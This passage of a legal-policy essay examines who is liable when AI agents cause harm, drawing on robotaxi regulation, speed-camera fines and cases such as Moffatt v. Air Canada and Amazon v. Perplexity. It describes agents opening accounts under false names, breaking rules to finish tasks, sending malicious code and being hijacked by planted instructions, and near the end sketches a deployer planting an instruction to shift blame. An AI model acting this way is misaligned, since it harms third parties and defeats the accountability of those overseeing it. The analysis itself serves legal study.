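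Since April 2026 the DMV has been able to limit the size of a fleet, its hours or the roads it uses, or require a human in the car. It can impose a limit immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. The company then has five days to request a hearing, which must take place within 21 days of the request, but the limit stays in force in the meantime. Owners who contest a camera fine, by contrast, normally get a hearing before they have to pay. Waymo has far more to lose than a car owner does, but delaying a limit on its fleet is also far more dangerous than delaying a fine.

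The freeway ban will stay in place until Waymo shows the DMV that it has fixed the problem, so Waymo has to explain its own software's behaviour. The order covered only California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides in all its markets, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

It was at best a slow success, since Waymo cars had driven into construction zones in May and the DMV's earlier restrictions and corrective actions had not prevented the November incidents. A video of the Highway 280 incident had also spread widely on social media. Regulators may find it easier to act on failures that other drivers can film than on those that only the company's data would show.

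### Koopman's objection

Koopman argues that the industry has spent years trying to keep manufacturers from being held responsible for reckless driving by their software. A human taxi driver owes other road users a duty of care, and a victim can sue the driver's employer for the driver's negligence. Koopman writes that when software drives, victims have to sue under product liability law, which is expensive and favours the car companies.

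Koopman's argument about remote assistants, the people who help a car when it gets stuck, starts with an imagined tram whose driver decides only when to stop and go. The company moves the driver to a remote office, then replaces the pedals with two buttons. Later, software handles most traffic lights, and the human decides only when the software can't determine whether a light is red. Finally, without changing the technology, the company renames the human a "remote assistant" and announces that nobody is driving. If the assistant wrongly presses "go" at a red light and causes a crash, the company can call it a design problem, even though a person made the mistake.

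In January 2024, a Waymo robotaxi ran a red light after a remote worker gave it a wrong command. A moped rider, probably reacting to the car, fell and slid but did not hit it.

According to Koopman, Waymo says that its assistants provide advice and support but do not directly control or steer the cars, and that the software makes all real-time driving decisions. This position has some merit, because an assistant who sees a few seconds of video has less information than a driver, and software that can reject bad advice adds a safeguard. But if the software nearly always follows the advice, calling someone an "assistant" is a weak reason to remove the duty of care.

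Koopman also overstates how far companies escape negligence claims, since American courts hear claims that a company was careless in designing a product or training its staff. A victim may still struggle to find out what the remote worker saw and which instruction the software followed, because the company holds those records.

A better reply is that a regulator can hold the company responsible for the whole service without deciding whether the assistant was driving. Britain's licensed operator must deal with problems during a journey whether software or staff caused them. California's freeway bar did not depend on finding a careless person either. But neither rule compensates the moped rider, so this approach addresses Koopman's worry about unaccountable companies better than the worry about injured people. California also requires companies to train their remote assistants, who must hold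 a driving licence, but this does not settle who is liable when an assistant makes a mistake.

### What a provider could vouch for

A company that vouches for software should answer for how that software behaves. This is the idea that carries over best to AI agents. To get a California permit, a manufacturer must certify that its driving system is designed to obey traffic law, except where breaking a rule is necessary for safety. It must also show that it can pay for injuries and damage. An agent's provider is in a similar position, because it assembles the service, can change it overnight and can usually stop every copy it hosts.

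Registration alone might lead the ticket seller in the invented case to a company with $500 in the bank. Requiring proof of ability to pay would address this problem. If a provider needed insurance before it could offer agents that spend money, the seller could sue someone able to pay.

Regulators could also copy the DMV's limited restrictions. If a provider's agents kept opening accounts in false names, an agency could bar the agents from opening any accounts until the provider fixed the fault. Customers could still use them to search or draft documents. This would protect other sellers as well as the one that complained.

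Companies that host AI agents could easily copy the emergency line that driverless car companies provide in California. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, and one emergency dispatcher who called the company waited on hold for 53 minutes. Since July 2026, California has required driverless car companies to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds, and to start directing their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official request. If an agent's host offered websites a similar line, the ticket seller could notice 20 suspicious accounts at midnight and ask the host to pause the agent before it opened the other 380.

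### A passenger can't tell the car to speed

The comparison fails because a deployer has more control over an agent's conduct than a robotaxi passenger has over the car's. The passenger chooses the destination but not how fast the car goes or whether it stops at a red light. A deployer can choose an agent's goal, the tools it may use, how much it can spend and what it should do when a website refuses it. When the ticket firm gives an order such as 400 tickets by morning, it sets the goal and also influences how the agent gets the tickets.

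Britain's immunity for the user in charge makes sense for someone who has no part in the driving, but it would therefore be too generous for most deployers. A narrower version could protect a deployer who gave the agent a lawful task, used it for a purpose the provider had approved and left its safeguards on. The UK AI Security Institute would not have qualified in July 2026, because it had switched off the developer's safeguards for its test. A small firm that asked a hosted agent to buy one ticket within the seller's rules would probably qualify.

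Driverless cars are also much easier than AI agents to test before anyone uses them. A company seeking a California permit for ordinary cars must complete at least 50,000 miles of testing at each stage, specify where and under what conditions its cars can drive themselves, and certify that they can't do so elsewhere. Only three companies had ever received a permit to deploy cars without a human driver when the Assembly's briefing appeared in June 2026. An agent with a web browser can visit almost any site and do tasks as different as buying shoes and editing code. A provider couldn't test all of that, but it could test a narrower service, such as an agent that only buys tickets.

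There is no agreed standard of conduct for AI agents. Britain's safety principles for self-driving cars must aim to make the cars at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver, and traffic law supplies most of the detail. AI agents, by contrast, may make purchases, publish material or run code, and each of these activities has its own rules.

Finally, Waymo develops the driving software, runs the service and owns the fleet, so it matters little in practice which of those roles the law holds responsible. An agent's developer, provider and deployer are often three different parties. By California's definition, the manufacturer would be the provider, which fits somebody else's model into a working service much as Waymo fits its system to a Jaguar. Unlike Waymo, however, many providers would be vouching for a model they did not train and can't fully inspect. A hobbyist who runs an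 open-weight model at home would be their own provider, so nobody else would vouch for the agent.

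## Who already answers for an agent under current law?

AI agents have no equivalent of Britain's authorised self-driving entity, so someone harmed by an agent has to rely on older law about contracts, negligence, hacking and defective products, along with a few recent statutes. Courts and legislators have mostly rejected the argument that nobody is responsible because software acted alone. They have found it much harder to decide which company or user is responsible.

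### Air Canada's chatbot

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot wrongly replied that customers could travel first and claim the reduction within 90 days. Its reply linked to a page that ruled out claims after the trip, and the airline refused to pay.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, held Air Canada liable for information its chatbot gave a customer. The airline had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". It ruled that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline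 was responsible for the whole site. It ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees.

The decision does not bind other courts, and it does not impose strict liability. Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, so the tribunal had to find that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care over the chatbot's accuracy. An airline with good test records might have defended itself better, but Air Canada did not even tell the tribunal what kind of system its chatbot was. The case was easy to bring because Moffatt knew whose chatbot it was and had a screenshot of its answer. The ticket seller in the invented case would start without either advantage.

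### Contracts that no human read

Contract law dealt with unattended software long before AI agents existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that every American state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts "without review or action by an individual". Two such programs can make a binding contract even if no person knew about it. Under the drafters' commentary, the program is a tool, and whoever uses it is responsible for the results. The drafters also considered software that could learn and rewrite its own instructions, and left courts to adapt the definition if such software appeared.

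The E-SIGN Act, a federal law from 2000, similarly stops courts from rejecting a contract just because an electronic agent made it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable" to the person it is supposed to bind. Parties can still argue over that condition. These laws defeat the objection that no human saw the contract, but they give little guidance on cases where an agent went far beyond its task.

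The United Nations trade-law commission's 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting treats an automated system's action as that of the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. But the other side can't rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew that or should have known. If a dealer's agent sold a $40,000 car for one dollar, the buyer probably couldn't enforce the sale. The ticket firm could not use this exception, because the seller thought it was dealing with 400 ordinary customers. A model law has no force until a country enacts it.

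Singapore's highest court ruled on unattended trading in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). In April 2017 a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, led to automated trades in which B2C2's software sold ether at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine noticed the next day and cancelled the trades, but the court held that it had no right to do so. The majority judged whether B2C2 had knowingly exploited a mistake by what the software's programmer knew and intended, since the software had no knowledge of its own. That approach works for a program that follows fixed rules, because somebody chose the rule that set the price, but with an AI model there may be no programmer who chose the conduct in dispute.

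*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes how Roman law limited a master's liability for a slave's dealings. The master was fully liable for contracts the slave made on direct orders, but if the slave was managing a fund, the master was liable only up to its value. A modern version could hold a deployer liable for unauthorised purchases only up to the agent's budget. This would be fair to sellers only if they could see the budget before dealing with the agent.

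Contract law may be more useful to the ticket seller than negligence law, because breach of contract usually doesn't depend on carelessness. If the seller's terms ban false names and the agent's acceptance of those terms binds the firm, the seller only has to prove the breach and the resulting loss. Scott Shambaugh had no contract with the operator of the agent that attacked him, so he could not have sued for breach.

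### What California's AB 316 takes away

Since January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants in lawsuits over harm from AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff", as FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* sets out. It applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, so it covers developers, providers and deployers. The law's definition of AI, reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, is broad enough to include much simpler systems than agents.

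AB 316 removes an excuse, but it doesn't create a new kind of claim or move the burden of proof. An analysis by the California Legislature explains that somebody suing for negligence must still prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the harm. The defendant can still bring evidence about causation, about whether the harm was foreseeable, and about the fault of others. Applied to the ticket firm, the law would sort its possible arguments like this:

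| What the firm might argue | Does AB 316 allow it? |
|---|---|
| The agent chose the false names by itself, so the firm is not responsible | No |
| No reasonable firm would have foreseen this | Yes, as evidence about foreseeability |
| A stranger planted the instruction | Yes, as evidence about causation and another person's fault |
| The developer released a faulty model | Yes, as evidence about another company's fault |
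| The firm had set an account limit, and the host's software ignored it | Yes, as evidence that the firm took care and the host did not |

The first two arguments are closely related. A firm that can't blame the agent's autonomy can still claim that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do. The success of that claim will depend on how specifically a court expects people to foresee harm. American negligence law usually requires only the general kind of harm to be foreseeable, not the exact way it happened. After the publicised incidents of 2026, a deployer would struggle to persuade a court that an agent breaking rules to finish a task was unforeseeable.

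The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted", which seems right. The California Senate Judiciary Committee recorded support from the California Federation of Labor Unions and opposition from the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology industry group. Both sides may have expected the bill to change more than it does, since a careful defendant can still make nearly all the arguments it could before.

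AB 316 also fits the seller's claim for $30,000 better than the authority's claim for a $40,000 penalty, because it refers to harm "to the plaintiff" and the authority has lost nothing. The seller could still lose, because California courts generally don't allow negligence claims for purely financial losses, whether or not AI is involved. In 2019 the state's supreme court applied this rule to businesses that had lost trade because of a huge gas leak near Los Angeles.

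### Whose permission counts on Amazon?

Amazon and the AI company Perplexity disputed who is responsible when a user's agent enters another company's computers. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an optional Assistant that can shop for the user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not welcome in the Amazon store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), Perplexity declined to use an identifying label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025.

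Amazon's main claim against Perplexity relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Amazon made a similar claim under California law.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted an injunction that barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and ordered Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data they had obtained. Customers had let the agents into their accounts, but Amazon had told Perplexity to stay out. The judge treated the user's permission and Amazon's authorisation as separate requirements, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that she relied on *Facebook v. Power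 Ventures*. In that case, a company that collected users' social media accounts in one place had kept entering Facebook after a warning letter.

Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the injunction about a week later. The court overturned it on 4 August.

Comet runs on the user's own computer and requests pages from Amazon like any other browser. The Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions such as where to click. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, so the appeals judges found that Perplexity itself had not entered Amazon's computers. They also found that Perplexity had not entered them through the Assistant, because the hacking law applies to a person who gains access and the Assistant is "a tool, not a person".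 They concluded that the user was accessing Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

On this reasoning, Perplexity did not access Amazon's computers, so the court never had to decide whose permission counts. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes another reason for the result. The hacking law carries criminal penalties, so courts resolve its ambiguities in favour of defendants, and the judges worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary shoppers criminals.

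The ruling leaves Amazon other options. The judges expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions under tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reproduces a footnote confirming that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon could therefore close the accounts of customers who use agents, or perhaps sue them for breach of contract. Few retailers would want to sue their customers, but the option matters when a reseller buys 400 tickets.

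On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Yona. MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) reports that a software industry association supported the request, arguing that the ruling created "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible. On 10 September, the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to block the Assistant, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The August ruling stands, and the case has gone back to the trial court. The judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the hacking claims, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), so the final judgment could still differ.

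### Where the Perplexity ruling may not reach

The ticket firm's agent runs on a hosted service, so the provider's servers would probably connect directly to the ticket seller's. A court could then find that the provider accessed the seller's computers. Wilson Sonsini therefore advises AI companies to avoid direct connections. This is sensible legal advice, but the route of a connection is an odd basis for accountability, because a provider could shift responsibility to its users just by routing traffic through their machines.

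Comet's users also asked for what the agent did, but the Australian who wanted a place in a fitness class apparently never asked the agent to hack the booking system. Under the American hacking law, that user may lack the necessary intent, the agent is not a person, and a provider whose servers never connected to the booking system may not have accessed it. It's quite possible that nobody would be liable under that law, though the gym might still have a negligence claim.

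In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman compares the ruling with a 2007 case that closely resembles the ticket example. RMG supplied software that brokers used to buy scarce tickets, and on Goldman's reading it also relayed their purchase requests through various internet addresses to avoid being blocked. Ticketmaster won against RMG itself. Goldman suggests that a software provider may become legally responsible once it does enough to help its users, but that nobody yet knows how much help is enough.

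### Europe's product law

The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets people who suffer certain kinds of harm from a product claim against the companies that made it. It takes effect through each member country's own law and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Lawyers argued about whether the old directive, from 1985, covered software. The new one explicitly does, including AI systems used over the internet. An agent's provider would normally count as the manufacturer, and the developer could be liable as the maker of a defective component. Free, open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside any commercial activity.

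Liability is strict, but the claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. Suppose an agent asked to tidy a family's computer wipes years of photographs. The family can show what it asked for and what the agent deleted, but not what went wrong inside the model.

Under the directive, once the family has enough evidence to make its claim plausible, a court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the provider refuses, the court presumes that the agent was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the agent broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage the family suffered, or obviously malfunctioned during foreseeable use. If the agent is found defective and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.

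For very complex products, the court also presumes a defect or a causal link if the family shows that it is likely and still faces excessive difficulty in proving it after disclosure. The provider can rebut any of these presumptions. Compared with the presumption that an owner was driving, these rules put the burden on the party with the best evidence, and no driver's licence or criminal record is at stake.

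Two other rules suit agents well. If a later update under the manufacturer's control created the defect, the manufacturer can't escape liability by showing that the product was safe when first sold. A third party's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability either. So if an agent was defective because planted instructions could hijack it too easily, the provider could not shift the family's loss to an unknown attacker.

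But the directive would not help the ticket seller. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or loss of data they did not use professionally. A business with a purely financial loss cannot claim, and neither can someone whose only harm is to their reputation, which was Shambaugh's main complaint.

The European Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022 to help with fault-based claims. It would have covered deployers as well as providers, and businesses could have used it where national law allowed their claims. A claimant would have had to prove that the defendant was at fault, that the fault had probably influenced the AI's output, and that the output caused the harm. The court could then have presumed the link between the fault and the output.

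Under the presumption, the ticket seller would have had to prove that the firm failed to set an account limit it had a duty to set, but not how the model came to open 400 accounts. But for an AI system outside the EU's high-risk category, the presumption would have applied only if the court found the link between the failure and the model's actions excessively difficult to prove. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims against careless deployers therefore still depend on each country's ordinary rules.

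### American claims against providers and developers

The United States has no single statute like the EU directive, but a court there has let job applicants pursue discrimination claims against Workday, whose software screens candidates for employers. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) explains that the claims proceeded on the theory that the screening tool acted as the employers' agent, which could make Workday directly liable. The theory depends on employers having handed part of their hiring to the vendor, so it's unclear how far it would extend to a provider whose customers choose every task.

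Some members of Congress have proposed going further than current law. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill, would apply product liability law to AI systems and allow federal and state attorneys general, as well as private claimants, to sue, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *One Pager*. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

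The SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and a Republican, may be the most important proposal for unattended agents. The announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), concentrates on safety rules and incident reports for the most advanced models. But the discussion draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The AISI incident fits that description fairly well, because the maintainer who received malicious code was a third party and neither Anthropic nor AISI wanted the agent to send it.

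The developer's liability would depend largely on whose intention counts. If a stranger plants an instruction or the ticket firm orders the false names, the stranger or the firm intends the result, but the developer doesn't. A rule based only on the developer's intention would make it liable for its customers' deliberate wrongs. It would make more sense to hold the developer liable when neither it nor the deployer intended the act, and to decide separately whether an act caused by a planted instruction counts as unintended.

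Congress has not passed the SAFE AI Act, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues still rate it the strongest of three serious bills on frontier AI. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

### When one agent hires another

Responsibility becomes harder to trace when agents from several companies work together. An orchestrating agent splits a task among specialist agents, which other companies may have built. Srinivasan, writing on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, points out that the orchestrating agent may choose these specialists while it works, in which case no human approved the combination.

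Autonomous agents create problems for several kinds of claim. Product liability law has rules for a manufacturer that builds another company's component into its product, but they assume the manufacturer picked the component in advance. Vicarious liability requires that somebody authorised the act. And if several companies contributed to the harm, a court can't easily divide the loss without a record of what each agent passed to the next.

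Srinivasan proposes logging every handoff, including which agent acted, who built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. Each agent would also carry an identity that can be traced to its developer, meaning the company that built it. One of Srinivasan's options for dividing the loss is a rebuttable presumption that the orchestrating agent's developer bears primary responsibility.

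Suppose the ticket firm's agent asked another company's specialist agent to open one account, and the specialist opened 400. If the seller brought a claim today, the two companies could spend years blaming each other. Under the presumption, the seller could claim first against the company behind the orchestrating agent, which could respond with a handoff log showing that it had requested only one account. That company designed the software that selects specialists and is well placed to keep the log, so the presumption has the rational connection that American civil courts require.

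The presumption would be less helpful if the ticket firm had assembled the orchestrating agent itself from free software, since the firm would then be presumed responsible. A small company could also have to pay for the failures of a much larger one whenever the log was incomplete. It would be fairer to make every company in the chain keep its own record and to presume that whichever one fails to produce its record is responsible.

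Srinivasan also worries that AB 316 does not specify which of several companies loses the autonomy defence. This seems less of a problem than how to divide the losses, because the law's wording covers anyone who developed, modified or used the AI. All the companies in the chain would probably lose the defence, but they could still blame one another.

### Drawing a map of cause and effect

Mukherjee and Chang propose a method for sorting out such arguments. A court would draw a causal graph, a diagram with a point for each person, company and AI system, and arrows showing which influenced which. It would then examine how each AI system operated, treating the system's goals as indirect evidence of human intent, its predictions as evidence of foresight, and its safeguards as evidence of care.

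In the running example, a user asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot starts a group of agents called ScraperBots, which copy large amounts of protected material. Nobody can sue the bots. The user made a lawful and very general request, and the developer can argue that its product has many lawful uses. On the graph, arrows run from the developer and the user to CreatorBot, then through the ScraperBots to the copyright owners. It would suggest that the developer is responsible if CreatorBot had no check on copying, or that the user is if they had switched a check off.

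Mukherjee and Chang also discuss a real case from 2018, in which an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided there was no basis for charging the company, but they charged the safety driver in the car, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Mukherjee and Chang think that blame in such cases can fall on the nearest human, however little control that person had. The safety driver was partly at fault, since federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But the investigators also criticised Uber's supervision of its drivers and its assessment of the risks, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving. A causal graph would show the court all these choices together.

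The method is weakest where it uses an AI's predictions as evidence of human foresight. The model in the AISI replays could usually predict the harm, but that doesn't show that anybody at AISI or Anthropic foresaw the attack. Test results, earlier complaints and warnings would be much better evidence of what people knew. The graph also depends on the same logs as every other proposal, so a court can't draw an arrow for a handoff that nobody recorded.

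### The 400 tickets under present law

Current law deals best with a firm that told its agent to use false names. The instruction shows intent, the agent was the firm's tool, and the seller can sue for breach of contract and probably fraud. *Amazon v. Perplexity* also makes it easier to argue that the firm, as the user, accessed the seller's computers. AB 316 adds little because the firm would not be blaming the agent.

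The law is reasonably clear that a dishonest employee is personally liable, but less clear on whether the firm is liable too. Vicarious liability may not cover a purely private scheme, but the seller could argue that the firm gave the employee access to the agent and took no care over how they used it.

The law leaves a much larger gap when a stranger plants an instruction that the agent follows. The stranger is liable in theory but will rarely be found. Contract rules attribute an electronic agent's actions to the person using it, but a court might doubt that the firm was using the agent while it followed the stranger's instruction. AB 316 lets the firm blame the stranger, so the seller might have to prove that the firm was careless and then overcome California's limits on claims for financial loss.

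If the fault lay in the model, the seller probably has a good contract claim against the firm, because the firm can breach a contract without being careless. The firm may have to bear most of the loss, since software contracts usually limit what it can recover from the developer. The seller would struggle to sue the developer directly in California or Europe because its loss is purely financial. The draft SAFE AI Act comes closest to filling this gap, if its final text covers financial losses.

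## Do owner-based fines change behaviour, and how are they evaded?

Making one firm pay for the 400 tickets might not make the next firm more careful. No authority has run a scheme that fines the owners of AI agents, so the best evidence comes from speed cameras. In most studies, cameras reduced speeding and crashes nearby, but a small group of drivers keeps speeding and many owners avoid the fines.

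### What happens near a camera

*Effectiveness of speed cameras in reducing speed* (Amancio, Cecy Gadda and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 studies and pooled the results of 13. Average speed fell by 7.57 km/h (95% confidence interval 4.66 to 10.48). The results varied widely, almost entirely because of real differences between the studies rather than chance, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular road.

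Many drivers brake for a speed camera and then speed up again, sometimes going faster than before. Researchers call this a "kangaroo jump". It is less common where cameras stand close together. Several studies found hidden cameras more effective, because drivers can't tell where to slow down.

The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, summarises a separate review of 51 studies on speed cameras. Collisions fell by 19%, and severe or fatal ones by 21%, compared with sites that had no cameras. The evidence on red-light cameras is more mixed. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Impact of Speed and Red Light Cameras* reports that some studies found fewer side-on crashes but possibly more rear-end ones.

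These reviews cover cameras in general, not fines for owners specifically. Their 51 studies include some from countries that the European Commission lists as holding the driver responsible (Germany, Norway and Finland) and some from countries that hold the owner responsible (Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands).

### Evidence from New York

New York City is a better test of owner liability, because the owner owes the $50 fine whoever was driving. The fine adds no licence points. The city's transport department evaluates its own cameras in *New York City Automated Speed Enforcement Program 2024 Report* (NYC DOT, 2024). On streets that got cameras in 2022, deaths and injuries fell by 3%, from 1,085 in 2021 to 1,052 in 2023. On stretches of the same streets more than a quarter of a mile from any camera, they rose by 11%, from 3,068 to 3,415.

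The department reports this as 14% fewer injuries, but 14 is the gap in percentage points. The reduction is about 13% when measured against the trend on the comparison stretches. The cameras may not account for all of it, because the city puts them where crashes have been common, and injuries often fall after an unusually bad year anyway.

A change in the law allowed a stronger test. Until August 2022 the cameras had to be off overnight and at weekends. The department compared injuries in the year before the change with those in the year after it:

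| | Nights and weekends (cameras newly on) | Weekday daytime (cameras already on) |
|---|---|---|
| Camera sites | Down 7.6% | Up 3.7% |
| Comparison sites | Up 1.4% | Up 5.6% |

The night and weekend figure was 11.3 points better than the daytime one at the camera sites and 4.2 points better at the comparison sites, so something else was also making those hours safer. Subtracting the 4.2 points leaves an effect of about 7 points, slightly less than the 9% the department reports. The city's choice of camera sites can't easily explain this result, because the same sites had cameras throughout. The department gives no margin of error.

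NYU Tandon's *NYC speed cameras take six months to change driver behavior* describes a study of more than 1,800 of the city's cameras between 2019 and 2021. Crashes fell by 14% and speeding violations by 75%, and most cameras took up to six months to become strongly effective. The fall in crashes is better evidence that drivers changed their behaviour, because violations by drivers who cover their number plates aren't counted.

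### Slowing down before the first fine

Drivers in Minneapolis slowed down after the city installed speed cameras, while it was still sending only warnings and no fines. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *An Automated Speed Camera Pilot Program in Minneapolis Reduced Speeding* (2026) compares speeds at five sites before the cameras arrived and in their first month, October 2025. Speeding fell by about 30% and extreme speeding by 76%. The city attributed the drop to the warnings and the road signs, according to the Star Tribune's *Speeding down 30% in Minneapolis where cameras were installed*.

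Citations began in November, and by December speeding was down 51%, according to Axios' *Speeding still dropping at Minneapolis speed camera sites* (2026). These comparisons include no similar streets without cameras, and December snow may slow drivers regardless of fines. Fawley expects an independent evaluation by early 2029.

Minnesota drivers slowed down even though an owner can cancel a camera fine by swearing they weren't the driver. Most people apparently respond to a penalty they could escape. A prompt notice might similarly affect a deployer who had been careless, though nobody has tested this. It would probably have little effect on a firm that had ordered the false names.

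### Is it better to charge the owner or the driver?

No completed study isolates the effect of charging the owner instead of the driver. NHTSA has commissioned one for $470,645, due to finish at the end of December 2026, and says little earlier research exists. It cites a 2019 comparison by Calvert, Overberg and Rust, which found more repeat offenders in selected cities that held the owner liable than in selected cities that held the driver liable.

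The penalties in those cities also differed. Minimum fines were $35 to $75 without licence points where the owner was liable, and $160 to $280 with points where the driver was liable. The heavier penalties could explain the whole difference in results. For AI agents, a legislature could combine owner liability with large penalties, but the comparison does not show how well that would work.

### The drivers who keep speeding

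Of the vehicles that received a New York speed-camera notice in 2023, 74% received only one or two, but 68,881 received ten or more. NYC DOT found that vehicles with more than 20 violations in a year were five times as likely as an ordinary driver's vehicle to be in a crash that killed or severely injured someone. The fines therefore work least well on some of the most dangerous drivers.

Streetsblog NYC's *The Speeding Situation in New York City Is Even Worse Than It Seems* (2026) describes an Audi that had collected more than $63,000 in speeding and red-light tickets since 2023. In 2025 alone it collected $18,000, which is about 360 tickets at $50 each, or almost one a day. The car was still on the road in March 2026. Moran's *Super Speeders* (2024) notes that tickets from police officers, by contrast, add licence points, and that four violations within 18 months can lead to a suspension.

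A firm could treat penalties for its agent as a business cost in the same way. Suppose the ticket-resale firm makes $40 on each ticket and owes $100 for each false account. If the authority catches only one false account in four and collects the penalty each time, the average cost is $25 an account, and the firm still makes $15. Ignoring compensation, the penalty removes the profit only if the authority collects it on at least 40% of false accounts.

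New York's transport department supports fitting the worst offenders' cars with a device that stops them from exceeding the speed limit. The device would work no matter who was driving or how rich the owner was. A court could similarly order an agent's host to limit how many accounts the agent can open, though the firm running the agent might then move it to another host.

### Plates that lead to nobody, or to the wrong person

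In the first half of 2023, New York City rejected 1,076,182 camera events, 22% of the total, because the vehicle had a missing, temporary or obscured plate. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Department of Transportation’s Speed Camera* (2024) estimates that these rejections lost the city $54 million in fines. The problem had grown quickly, and the auditors found no evidence that the transport department had acted on it. Newer cameras have since helped. Streetsblog NYC reports that the share of unreadable plates fell from about 22% in July 2024 to less than 14% in December 2025.

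Not all of these drivers were cheating. Dealers put temporary paper tags on newly sold cars, and the cameras can read them. But the city can't send a ticket because states don't give it access to the registration data, according to Streetsblog NYC (2026). A website could have the same problem with an agent identifier if the registry refused to reveal the name registered to it.

Other drivers use plates from a different vehicle. City Council investigators checked 768 parked vehicles with out-of-state plates and found that nearly a fifth had plates not registered to them, according to Streetsblog NYC (2025). The investigators chose streets known for out-of-state plates, so the figure doesn't describe the whole city.

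False plates can also send the fine to an innocent person. Streetsblog NYC (2023) found mopeds carrying cheap souvenir plates that matched the real plate of a man who lived outside the city. The city routinely dismissed his tickets, but new ones kept arriving.

The likely equivalent for agents is the use of someone else's credentials. If a stranger stole the ticket firm's key and used it to run another agent, the firm would get the $40,000 penalty. This mistake would be harder to spot than one caused by a souvenir plate, because a photograph shows that a moped is not the registered car, while two programs using the same key may look identical to a website. The firm would need its own log to show that its agent was idle that night.

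### A false name on the form

When owners can pass the charge to the driver, some name the wrong person. In 2003 a speed camera caught the car of Chris Huhne, a British politician who later joined the cabinet. His wife at the time, Vicky Pryce, falsely said she had been driving and took the points on her licence. The lie came out after their marriage ended, when she told journalists about it. In 2013 a court jailed each of them for eight months.

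Marcus Einfeld, a retired Australian federal judge, contested a A$77 speeding fine in 2006 by swearing that a friend had borrowed his car, but the friend had died in 2003. Einfeld went to prison in 2009 for perjury and perverting the course of justice. Newspapers exposed his lie, so the number of prosecutions is a poor guide to how often people escape fines by falsely naming another driver.

Licence points create much of the temptation to name a false driver, because a driver close to a ban has reason to pay someone else to take them. Owners in New York gain nothing from a false name, since they owe the $50 penalty whoever drove. Strict owner liability has this advantage only if the penalty carries no points.

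A company can pay the penalty for not naming the driver instead of lying about who drove. Even under Western Australia's doubled penalty, that could be a cheap way to protect an employee who needs their licence for work.

An agent's deployer might do best to falsely blame an unknown stranger. The ticket firm could write an instruction, plant it on a web page and send its agent there. The log would accurately show that the agent read the instruction before opening the accounts. To uncover the trick, an investigator would have to find out who controlled the page and why the agent visited it. No source documents a deployer doing this, but it would take little technical skill.

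### Owners who don't pay

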